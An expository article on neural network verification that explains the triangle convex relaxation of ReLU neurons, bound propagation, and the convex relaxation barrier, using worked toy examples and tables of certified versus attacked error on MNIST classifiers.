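# The single-neuron convex relaxation barrier and multi-neuron relaxations in neural network verification

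## Verifying a neural network exactly and by relaxation

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network gives acceptable outputs for every input in a specified set. Testing covers only the inputs tried, and a very slight change to an image can change a classifier's output. A verifier instead analyzes the network's weights and returns a proof, a counterexample or, quite often, no answer. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied verification to prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft and proved, for instance, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

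Exact proofs take a lot of computation, so most fast verifiers replace each nonlinear neuron with a convex over-approximation, a simple shape that contains all the neuron's possible input-output pairs, and then bound the network's output. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that even the best convex over-approximation of each neuron separately leaves a large gap between the bound and the exact answer. It called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Later researchers have tried to get past it by relaxing several neurons together, adding further inequalities, and splitting the problem into cases. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proved that relaxing neurons together, even whole layers at a time, still cannot give exact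 bounds for some networks.

### Network, input region and property

A ReLU network alternates affine layers and ReLU layers. An affine layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix and adds a vector of constants. A ReLU layer applies y = max(0, x) to each number in the resulting vector, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each x is the input, or pre-activation, of one neuron, and y is that neuron's output. The last layer is affine and gives one score per class, and the network's prediction is the class with the highest score.

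The input region is usually a box around one image, containing every input whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most some small ε. One benchmark in VNN-COMP, the yearly contest for verifiers, sets ε to 1/255 for small colour photographs (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Each colour value can then change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

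The robustness property holds if the true class has the highest score everywhere in the box. To prove it, a verifier checks, for each rival class, that the minimum over the box of the true class's score minus the rival's is positive. This difference is an affine function of the last hidden layer, so the verifier can fold it into the network as a single output, the margin F. A classifier with 200 classes needs 199 minimisations, one per rival.

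A toy network with one input v between −1 and 1 and two neurons is small enough to work out by hand:

F(v) = 0.2 + max(0, v + 0.5) − max(0, v)

The margin is 0.2 for every v up to −0.5, rises to 0.7 at v = 0, and stays at 0.7 after that. Its minimum is 0.2, so the property holds.

### Why exact answers are expensive

The pre-activation bounds l and u of a neuron are numbers that enclose its input x for every network input in the allowed region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron outputs x, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and it is no harder to handle than an affine layer because it is affine over the region. If l < 0 < u, x can be negative or positive, and the neuron is called unstable. Both neurons of the toy network are unstable, with bounds of −0.5 and 1.5 for the first and −1 and 1 for the second.

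The difficulty comes entirely from the unstable neurons. Once each is fixed as active (x positive) or inactive (x negative), the network is affine, and finding the lowest margin is a linear programme, which minimises a linear function under linear equations and inequalities. Linear programmes are solvable in polynomial time, but m unstable neurons allow up to 2^m sign patterns, each with its own linear programme. In the toy network, only three of the four patterns can occur, because no v makes the second neuron active while the first is inactive.

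The aircraft networks of Katz and colleagues have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2^300, or about 10^90, on/off patterns. Fewer patterns can occur when the input has few dimensions. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) recall in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that the m neurons of a single layer cut a d-dimensional input space into a number of cells that grows at most like m^d, which is far below 2^m when d is small. For a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, d is 3,072, so this bound does not help.

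A mixed-integer programme encodes all the activation patterns in one problem. It is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers, here a 0 or a 1 for each unstable neuron to mark it inactive or active. Solvers can discard many patterns at a time, but in the worst case they still need exponential time.

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect nothing better. A decision problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. The class coNP is defined the same way, but with certificates for "no" answers. Deciding whether some input in the region produces a bad output is NP-complete. Deciding whether all inputs produce good outputs is therefore coNP-complete, since it is the same question with yes and no exchanged. *Robustness Verification in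 Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) proved coNP-completeness for the exact robustness property above, in which one class wins throughout a box.

The hardness proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network. 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". The network has one input for each variable, small groups of ReLUs evaluate the clauses, and the output is the number of satisfied clauses, so an input that brings the output to the total number of clauses solves the formula.

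Network inputs are real numbers, but truth values are 0 or 1, so Katz and colleagues included a small subnetwork meant to restrict the inputs to those two values. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that it let through every number between 0 and 1. Their replacement computes −|x − ½| + ½ up to sign, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. A counterexample input might need too many digits to serve as a certificate, so they used the pattern of active and inactive neurons instead, which a single linear programme can check. It follows that a network with a bounded number of ReLUs can be verified in polynomial time.

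Restricting the shape of the network does not make the problem much easier. Froese and colleagues showed that it stays coNP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, for any input region that contains an open set. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved NP-completeness for deep networks only four neurons wide, with boxes as input regions. Allowing a tolerance does not remove the difficulty either. Bournez and colleagues also showed that, at width six, it is NP-complete to distinguish the case where some output comes within δ of the bad region from the case where every output stays more than 2δ away.

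### Attacks, incomplete verifiers and complete verifiers

An attack searches the box for an input with a negative margin. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at some point in the box, follows the gradient of the margin downhill, and moves the input back into the box whenever a step takes it outside. If the attack succeeds, the property is false, and anyone can check the counterexample. If it fails, the property may still be false. On the toy network, an attack that starts at v = 0.5 gets stuck because the margin is flat there, at 0.7, although it is lower further to the left. Restarts make such failures less likely, but they can't prove that the property holds. The designers of one VNN-COMP benchmark ran 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each to remove the cases that were easy to break.

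A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every property exactly. Sources define these terms slightly differently. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) counts a false alarm as a failure of completeness, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound verifier's counterexamples, as well as its proofs, to be correct. Mao and colleagues call a relaxation complete if it gives exact bounds in all cases.

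Verifiers that use only over-approximation are sound but incomplete. When their bound is too loose, they end in what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know" state, even if the property is true. The hardness results imply that, unless P = NP, any sound polynomial-time verifier will fail to prove some true properties. Mixed-integer solvers and branch and bound are both complete. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one with a relaxation.

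Practical tools combine these methods. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, typically handles control problems. The tool first runs a PGD attack, then computes sound bounds in a single pass that takes little compute, and uses branch and bound only if the property is still undecided. In the main track of the contest, it proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in 2026, as in the year before, used branch and bound with bounds computed on graphics processors.

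Network size alone does not reliably indicate how hard verification will be. The contest includes a network with 138 million parameters, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change, and shrinking the input region this way can never make a stable neuron unstable. The contest also includes much smaller image classifiers that were trained with verification in mind. For these, the designers deliberately included some properties that α,β-CROWN had failed to decide in 1,000 seconds.

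Soundness proofs also assume exact arithmetic, which real tools do not use. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so a proof and a refutation of the same property could in principle both count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers still recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, including one case for α,β-CROWN and 94 for the tool in fourth place.

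### Bounding the margin from below

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. The graph of an unstable ReLU is not convex, because it contains the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 0.5). A convex relaxation encloses the graph in a convex set. The tightest such set is the convex hull, which for a single ReLU is a triangle.

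A linear function has the same minimum over a closed, bounded set as over the convex hull of that set. If a verifier had the convex hull of all true executions of the network, meaning every combination of input, neuron values and output that can occur, it could therefore find the exact margin with one linear programme. That hull is far too complicated to compute for networks of useful size, so fast verifiers take hulls of small pieces, such as single neurons, and impose all the resulting constraints at once. The set these constraints define contains every true execution, plus points that no input produces. The minimum over this larger set cannot exceed the true margin, so a positive lower bound proves that the margin is positive, but a negative one may come from one of the extra points.

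Many verifiers avoid solving even the linear programme and use bound propagation instead. This method writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last ReLU outputs and carries linear bounds backwards to the input. At each unstable neuron, it replaces y with a line below the ReLU if y's weight is positive and a line above it if the weight is negative. The lower line is y ≥ αx with any slope α from 0 to 1, and the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph at l and u. The method then substitutes the affine layer that produced x, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating these steps back to the input produces one linear function that lies below the margin throughout the box. Setting each input to the end of its range that makes its term smallest minimises this function. The same procedure, run for each earlier neuron in turn, gives the pre-activation bounds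 l and u. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient computation.

On the toy network, with α = 0.5, the first neuron is at least 0.5(v + 0.5) and the second is at most 0.5(v + 1). The terms in v cancel:

F(v) ≥ 0.2 + 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.05

Other slopes give worse bounds (−0.8 for α = 0 and −0.3 for α = 1), and a linear programme over the two triangles also gives −0.05. The verifier therefore cannot prove the property, even though it is true. Splitting the region at v = 0 would be enough to prove it. When v is positive, the margin is exactly 0.7, and when v is negative, the second neuron is off and the bound rises to 0.2.

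Put the relaxed bound on a number line together with the value from the attack that got stuck at v = 0.5, and the true minimum has to lie between them:

```
relaxation      true minimum                          attack
----|--+-------------|----------------------------------|----> margin
-0.05  0            0.2                                0.7
```

The relaxation's bound of −0.05 and the attack's value of 0.7 differ by 0.75, so neither can be wrong by more than that. We know that the relaxation is 0.25 too low and the attack 0.5 too high only because the toy network can be solved exactly. Salman and colleagues compared relaxations with PGD attacks in the same way on larger networks. In some experiments they also used a mixed-integer solver, but on some networks it ran out of time before closing the gap.

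## The triangle relaxation of a single ReLU

The linear programme that gave −0.05 on the toy network replaced each of the two neurons with a triangle. Ehlers (2017) proposed this relaxation in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* as part of a verifier named Planet. Planet searches over the on/off states of the neurons and uses the triangles to approximate the whole network linearly, which helps it rule out impossible combinations. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) state in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that Planet's relaxation is tighter than the one in Reluplex. Salman and colleagues credit Ehlers with the triangle, while Mao and colleagues cite a 2018 paper for it by Wong and Kolter, whose method was also used to train robust networks.

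### Three inequalities and why they suffice

Take an unstable neuron, so that l < 0 < u. Between l and u, the graph of the ReLU consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The triangle with these three corners has one inequality for each side:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The first two inequalities hold on the graph because y is the larger of 0 and x. The third holds because its right-hand side is the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u), and the graph of a convex function never rises above the line joining its ends. The three inequalities together imply l ≤ x ≤ u, since the upper line is below 0 to the left of l and below x to the right of u, leaving no y that satisfies all three.

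The inequalities describe a convex set that contains the graph, so this set contains the convex hull. To show that it contains nothing more, write an arbitrary point (x, y) of the set as a weighted average of the three corners, all of which lie on the graph. The weights are:

- y/u on the corner (u, u)
- (y − x)/(−l) on the corner (l, 0)
- 1 minus the other two on the corner (0, 0)

They add up to 1 and give the right coordinates, so we only need to check that none is negative. The first is non-negative exactly when y ≥ 0, and the second exactly when y ≥ x. Multiplying the third by the positive number −lu gives u(x − l) − (u − l)y, which is non-negative exactly when the upper inequality holds. Every point of the set is therefore a weighted average of true input-output pairs, and the set is their convex hull. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves the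 same result from the corners and adds that the upper inequality is not redundant.

For l = −1 and u = 1, the upper inequality becomes y ≤ (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 the neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 1/2. For any l and u, the excess is greatest at x = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). Tighter pre-activation bounds reduce this excess. Halving both l and u halves it and cuts the triangle's area to a quarter. If l or u reaches 0, the triangle becomes a line segment, the neuron is stable, and the relaxation is exact.

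### The same triangle from the mixed-integer encoding

Let z be the variable that marks a neuron as inactive (0) or active (1) in a mixed-integer programme. The usual encoding keeps y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x and adds two upper limits:

y ≤ uz

y ≤ x − l(1 − z)

When z = 0, the first limit forces y to 0, and y ≥ x then requires x ≤ 0. When z = 1, the second limit becomes y ≤ x, so y = x, and y ≥ 0 requires x ≥ 0. In each case, the other limit repeats one of the pre-activation bounds. The encoding is therefore exact, provided that l ≤ x ≤ u.

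A solver usually starts by dropping the whole-number requirement and letting z take any value from 0 to 1. To see which pairs (x, y) this permits, eliminate z. The first limit says that z is at least y/u, and the second that z is at most (x − l − y)/(−l). A suitable z can exist only if

y/u ≤ (x − l − y)/(−l)

Multiplying by −lu and collecting the terms in y gives (u − l)y ≤ u(x − l), which is the upper side of the triangle. Conversely, for any point of the triangle, z = y/u lies between 0 and 1 and satisfies both limits. When l = −1 and u = 1, the limits are y ≤ z and y ≤ x + 1 − z, and adding them eliminates z and gives 2y ≤ x + 1. The point (0, 1/2) has z = 1/2, halfway between off (z = 0) and on (z = 1).

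With the same l and u, the solver's first linear programme thus gives the same bound as the triangles, unless the solver adds further inequalities. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that eliminating z does not change the quality of the relaxation. Doing so removes one variable per neuron, but a linear programme for a modern network may still need millions of variables and constraints.

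### Keeping one lower line

Bound propagation keeps the triangle's upper side but only one line below the ReLU, because keeping both lower sides can make the number of linear bounds on a neuron grow exponentially with the depth of the network (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*).

The single lower line y ≥ αx, with α from 0 to 1, is sound because αx is a weighted average of 0 and x, and y is at least as large as both. Every point in the triangle satisfies y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, so it also satisfies y ≥ αx. The region between the lower and upper lines therefore contains the whole triangle, plus some extra points. So for given pre-activation bounds, a method with one lower line cannot give a tighter bound than the linear programme over the triangles.

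The methods differ in how they choose α. Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify, three verifiers from 2018, use the slope of the upper line, u/(u − l), which turns the region into a parallelogram. CROWN, introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), lets the slope vary from neuron to neuron. So does DeepPoly, which is mathematically the same for ReLU networks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this freedom let CROWN certify input changes up to 26% larger as harmless than Fast-Lin could. For a network of more than 10,000 neurons, CROWN needed about a minute on one processor core.

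A common rule picks the slope that minimizes the area between the two lines. For a ReLU, this gives slope 1 if u > −l and slope 0 if u < −l. If u = −l, as on [−1, 1], every slope gives the same area. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, warn that minimizing the area need not give the tightest bound on the network's output. The toy network is an example of this, and only its first neuron, with bounds −0.5 and 1.5, needs a lower line.

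| Lower constraint on the first neuron | Area of its relaxed region | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| y ≥ x | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| y ≥ 0.75x, parallel to the upper line | 0.75 | −0.175 |
| y ≥ 0.5x, the best single slope | 1.0 | −0.05 |
| y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, the triangle | 0.375 | −0.05 |

The smallest-area rule would choose y ≥ x, which gives −0.3. The best slope gives a relaxation with twice that area, but it makes the terms in v cancel. A rule that treats each neuron separately can't take this cancellation into account.

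Many current tools therefore treat the slopes as parameters and improve them by gradient steps on the final bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, explain that with the best slopes this bound equals that of the linear programme over the triangles, if both use the same pre-activation bounds. By linear-programming duality, the programme's optimal bound can be proved by adding up its constraints with suitable weights. The weights on y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x combine these two constraints into a single constraint y ≥ αx, so one slope per neuron is enough to match the triangle bound for a given objective.

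The comparison above holds only when both methods use the same pre-activation bounds l and u, which isn't always the case in practice. Xu and colleagues also optimise the slopes that determine l and u for the earlier neurons. This can give a better final bound than a linear programme with fixed l and u, because tighter l and u make the triangles smaller.

### What "optimal" means

Salman and colleagues call the triangle the optimal convex relaxation of a ReLU in a narrow sense: it is the smallest convex set that contains the neuron's graph in the plane of its own input and output, when the input may take any value from l to u. No sound single-neuron convex relaxation with the same l and u can be tighter. Salman and colleagues start from this fact to prove a limit for a whole class of verifiers.

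Whether the triangles are also optimal for a layer depends on which combinations of pre-activations can occur. Salman and colleagues proved that if the pre-activations fill the entire box given by their bounds, the triangles together are exactly the convex hull of the ReLU layer. Each neuron's input can then vary independently of the others, so a joint constraint cannot tighten the relaxation. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* states that the triangles are not the tightest relaxation of a layer with several neurons, because they drop the dependencies between the neurons. This is consistent with the result of Salman and colleagues because the pre-activations of a real network usually fill only part of their box. In the toy network, the two pre-activations are v + 0.5 and v, so as v runs from −1 to 1, the pair moves only along the diagonal of a 2-by-2 square.

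The triangles are loose for the whole network in the same way, so they give −0.05 on the toy network instead of 0.2.

### Two functions worked by hand

Mao and colleagues use the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] to illustrate the loss. Its value is always 0, but suppose that a network computes it with two separate neurons, whose outputs are y₁ and y₂. Both neurons have the input x and the bounds −1 and 1, so the triangle places each output between max(0, x) and (x + 1)/2. At a given x, the difference y₁ − y₂ can be at most

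(x + 1)/2 − max(0, x) = (1 − |x|)/2

This is largest at x = 0, where it equals 1/2. Swapping the two neurons gives a minimum of −1/2, so the triangle relaxation bounds the function by [−1/2, 1/2]. With a single lower line of slope 0 or 1, the range widens to [−1, 1], the same as if we ignored x and gave each output the interval [0, 1].

The upper bound is attained at x = 0, y₁ = 1/2, y₂ = 0. Each neuron's relaxation allows these values, since (0, 1/2) is an average of true input-output pairs and (0, 0) is a true pair. The relaxation has lost the equation y₁ = y₂. The linear programme still requires both inputs to equal x, without which the difference could reach 1, but no constraint links the two outputs directly. Convexity does not cause this error. Every true execution has y₁ = y₂, and so does every average of true executions, so the convex hull of both neurons together would give exactly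 0.

The maximum of two numbers needs only one ReLU:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

If x₁ is larger, the ReLU adds the difference, and otherwise it adds nothing. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [0, 1]. The pre-activation x₁ − x₂ then ranges over [−1, 1], and the triangle gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Adding x₂ to both sides bounds the output:

x₂ + y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 ≤ 3/2

The relaxation reaches 3/2 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, whereas the true maximum is 1. (The lower bound is exact, since x₂ and y are both at least 0.)

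The bound is loose because the triangle constrains y only through the difference x₁ − x₂, which loses how y depends on x₁ and x₂ separately. A mismatch between neurons' outputs cannot be the cause, since there is only one neuron. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the pre-activation is 0, and the triangle allows y = 1/2, the average of the outputs at −1 and 1. Those pre-activations come from the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose average is (1/2, 1/2). At that point, y = 1/2 gives x₂ + y = 1, which is within the exact bound. But x₁ − x₂ is also 0 at (1, 1), so the linear programme can combine y = 1/2 with x₂ = 1 and reach 3/2. A relaxation that constrains y jointly with x₁ and x₂ recovers the exact bound. Baader and colleagues proved that no ReLU network computing max makes the triangle exact on every box.

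*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of the same loss with the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) on the same square. At the input (1, 0) the pre-activation is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but the triangle, with l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, allows an output of 0.25. The convex hull over both inputs allows only 0 there, because a corner of the square is not an average of other points in it.

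## The convex relaxation barrier and how it was measured

On the toy network, bound propagation with the best slope and the linear programme over the triangles both give a lower bound of −0.05, although the true minimum is 0.2. A better algorithm for the same relaxation would not improve this bound, because the linear programme already solves the relaxation exactly. Salman and colleagues fitted a family of fast verifiers, including every one they knew of that uses linear relaxations, into one framework and proved that the same bound limits them all. They then computed that bound on image classifiers to measure how far it is from the true minimum.

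### The relaxed problem

Write x_k for the pre-activations of hidden layer k and y_k for its outputs, with y_0 as the network's input. The exact problem is to minimise the margin over the input region, subject to two equations for every hidden layer:

x_k = W_k y_{k−1} + b_k

y_k = max(0, x_k)

Each pre-activation also stays between its bounds l and u. The relaxed problem replaces the second equation with a pair of inequalities:

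f(x_k) ≤ y_k ≤ g(x_k)

Here f is a convex function that lies on or below the activation function between l and u, and g is a concave function that lies on or above it.

Each verifier in the framework chooses f and g and solves the resulting problem exactly or approximately. The best f is the largest convex function below the activation, and the best g is the smallest concave function above it. For a ReLU, these give the triangle. The framework also covers sigmoid and tanh neurons, max pooling over non-overlapping windows, and any convex input region, although the experiments used only ReLU networks.

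The relaxed minimum depends on the bounds l and u, and within the framework a verifier gets the tightest bounds by computing them with the triangle relaxation too. The first layer's bounds are exact, because its pre-activations are affine functions of the input. They give the smallest possible triangles for the first layer, which give the tightest bounds the relaxation allows for the second layer, and so on to the output. The final linear programme gives the convex relaxation barrier. A single-neuron relaxation can do better only if l and u come from a stronger kind of method.

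### Why dual methods stop at the same bound

Some verifiers use a dual method, which drops equations from the constraints and adds their violations to the objective, each weighted by a number called a multiplier. A true execution of the network satisfies every equation, so its margin doesn't change. The minimum of the new objective is therefore a sound lower bound on the margin for any choice of multipliers, and the method searches for the multipliers that give the highest bound.

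In 2018, Wong and Kolter applied this idea to the relaxed problem, and Dvijotham and colleagues applied it to the exact problem. The second approach looks stronger because it keeps the true ReLU instead of replacing it with the triangle relaxation.

Salman and colleagues proved that both duals give the same bound as the best layerwise relaxation. They first showed that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimal value, provided that f and g have bounded slopes between l and u. This is standard duality for linear programmes, but their theorem also covers curved relaxations, including cases where the usual textbook condition fails because no point satisfies all the inequalities strictly. They then showed that the dual of the exact problem has the same optimal value as the dual of the best layerwise relaxation.

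The toy network shows why. Its two pre-activations satisfy x₁ = v + 0.5 and x₂ = v. Drop both equations and give them the multipliers 0.5 and −0.5:

0.2 + max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) + 0.5(v + 0.5 − x₁) − 0.5(v − x₂)

The terms in v cancel. Since max(0, x) − 0.5x equals |x|/2, the objective becomes

0.45 + |x₁|/2 − |x₂|/2

Without the equations, x₁ can take any value from −0.5 to 1.5, and x₂ any value from −1 to 1. The minimum is at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = ±1, where the objective is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. This equals the triangle bound, and by the theorems no other multipliers give a better bound.

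The same holds for any network. Once the equations are removed, each neuron's input x can take any value between l and u, and the neuron contributes a linear function of x and its output y. Such a function has the same minimum over the ReLU's graph as over the triangle, so replacing the graph with the triangle doesn't change the result.

Dual methods can't give tighter bounds than the barrier allows, but they have practical advantages. A solver can stop early and still have a sound bound, and for some curved activations the dual has a simple formula while the convex hull does not.

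### What lies outside the framework

The theorems cover only relaxations that constrain each neuron's output through that neuron's own pre-activation. A verifier can avoid the limit by relaxing a neuron over all the variables that feed it, or by constraining several neurons jointly. The theorems also don't cover exact search, branch and bound, semidefinite relaxations, or verifiers based on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the output can change as the input moves. Semidefinite relaxations took more than 80 minutes per image on two MNIST networks when Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) ran their newest version in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*.

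Salman and colleagues considered none of these alternatives strictly better, since each trades off speed and accuracy. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the triangle relaxation loses in practice, which the theorems do not show.

### The certified error of small classifiers

To compute the barrier, Salman and colleagues built a method called LP-ALL. It goes through the network layer by layer, solving linear programmes for the lower and upper bounds of every neuron using the triangle relaxations of all earlier layers. Finally, it solves a linear programme for each rival class.

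The computation is slow because it requires solving so many linear programmes. Salman and colleagues estimated that a network of 10,000 neurons and ten images would need about 100,000 of them, or roughly 11 days of computing at ten seconds each. Neurons in the same layer can be handled in parallel, so the team spread the work over a cluster of 1,000 machines. The whole study took around 100 million jobs and more than 22 CPU-years.

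Salman et al. compared LP-ALL with two methods that need less computation. LP-GREEDY is Wong and Kolter's bound propagation, which bounds each ReLU from below with a line parallel to its upper bound. LP-LAST takes the pre-activation bounds l and u from LP-GREEDY and solves only the final linear programmes exactly.

The first experiment measured robust error on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, or that some change of at most ε per pixel can make it misclassify. The share of images that are successfully attacked is a lower bound on robust error. A certificate proves that an image can't be an error, so the share of images without one is an upper bound. A mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit gave both bounds.

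Each network had ordinary training, adversarial training on images altered by a PGD attack, or certified training with Wong and Kolter's relaxation. All figures in the table are percentages of test images.

| Hidden layers | Training | ε | Attack | Exact search | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100 | adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17 | 4.18 to 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| 2 × 100 | adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
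| 1 × 500 | adversarial | 0.1 | 11.51 | 14.36 to 30.81 | 60.14 | 67.50 |
| 2 × 100 | ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| 2 × 100 | ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| 2 × 100 | ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37 | 53.37 to 94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 |
| 2 × 100 | certified | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| 2 × 100 | certified | 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

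For the adversarially trained network with two hidden layers at ε = 0.1, LP-GREEDY leaves 71.34% of the images uncertified. LP-ALL, which solves the relaxation exactly, lowers this by less than ten points, to 61.59%. Exact search found errors on 16.25% of the images, proved 65.63% robust, and ran out of time on the rest. LP-ALL's figure is therefore between 27 and 45 points above the true error rate.

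The undecided images make some rows much weaker evidence than others. For the ordinarily trained network at ε = 0.05, the true robust error could be anywhere from 53.37% to 94.04%, and LP-ALL might be only four points off. For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.03, exact search determines the true error to within 1.6 points, and LP-ALL's 10.04% is at least 1.7 times that error. LP-ALL still closes between 36% and 44% of the gap between LP-GREEDY and the true error, so solving the relaxation exactly is of some help at small ε.

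The three rows for ordinary training use the same network, so they show how the bound degrades as the input box grows. When ε goes from 0.02 to 0.03, the error that the attack finds doubles from about 10% to 20%, while the share of inputs that LP-ALL can't certify rises from 26% to 66%.

The results are very different after certified training. Exact search finished within its time limit on these networks, and at ε = 0.1 it gave a robust error of 14.45%, compared with 17.24% for LP-ALL and 18.32% for LP-GREEDY. At ε = 0.3, LP-ALL was only 0.32 percentage points above the exact robust error. That network has little practical use because it misclassifies 39.22% of the unaltered images, but it shows that the barrier can be very close to the exact value. Salman and colleagues concluded that the barrier is not necessarily a problem if the network can be trained to suit the relaxation.

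### Certified radii

The second experiment covered larger networks, including convolutional ones, and estimated how far each image can change before the prediction fails. The true radius is the largest ε at which no input in the box changes the prediction. A binary search with a verifier gives a lower bound on this radius, and a search with PGD gives an upper bound. The table gives averages over ten MNIST images, and its last column divides the PGD upper bound by the LP-ALL lower bound.

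| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 100 | adversarial | 0.0417 | 0.0438 | 0.0438 | 0.0812 | 1.9 |
| 9 layers of 100 | adversarial | 0.0194 | 0.0211 | 0.0254 | 0.0946 | 3.7 |
| 9 layers of 500 | adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0220 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 | 4.5 |
| small convolutional | ordinary | 0.0150 | 0.0163 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 2.8 |
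| small convolutional | adversarial | 0.0734 | 0.0771 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 | 1.8 |
| small convolutional | certified | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 1.4 |

On all MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack radius. After certified training, the factor was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the factor was between about 1.5 and 2 for most networks, whatever their training. Untrained networks with random weights had similar gaps, so training did not create the gap.

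These ratios are less certain than the robust-error figures because they come from only ten images per network and because the searches for LP-LAST and LP-ALL stopped at a resolution of 5% of the LP-GREEDY radius. Some of the apparent improvements, such as from 0.0417 to 0.0438, are therefore a single step of the search.

A more serious limit is that nobody knows the true radii. Salman and colleagues did not run exact search in this experiment, and a stronger attack might have found smaller failing radii. In the first experiment, PGD understated the robust error by one to three points on the four networks where exact search finished, far less than the gaps that LP-ALL left on the other networks. Most of the gap in the radii probably also comes from the relaxation, but those four networks were small and had certified training, so they are an imperfect guide to the rest.

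### Where the looseness comes from

Salman and colleagues suggested three causes of the gap: the box around each layer's pre-activations, the loose bounds that accumulate from layer to layer, and the precision lost at each unstable neuron.

The triangles have to be sound for every combination of pre-activations in the box, including combinations that no input produces. In a network with one hidden layer, this explains the whole gap, because the triangles give exact bounds when inputs can produce every combination in the box. For example, LP-ALL overstates the robust error of the network with a single layer of 500 neurons by at least 29 points, even though that network's pre-activation bounds are exact.

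Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, reached the same diagnosis for α-CROWN, which propagates bounds with optimised slopes. They separate geometric loss, which comes from enclosing the pre-activations in too large a region, from functional loss, which comes from using poor linear bounds over that region. They show that α-CROWN has no functional loss for a single layer, because with the right slopes its bound equals the exact minimum over the box enclosing the pre-activations, so any loss there comes from the box. The remedy is to restore the missing dependencies, either by relaxing a neuron over all its inputs or by adding constraints that link several neurons.

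Errors also accumulate in deeper networks. Suppose a neuron in the next layer takes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) as its input. The triangles show only that this difference lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The neuron's true output is always 0, but the verifier treats the neuron as unstable and allows outputs up to 1/2, and this error carries into every later layer.

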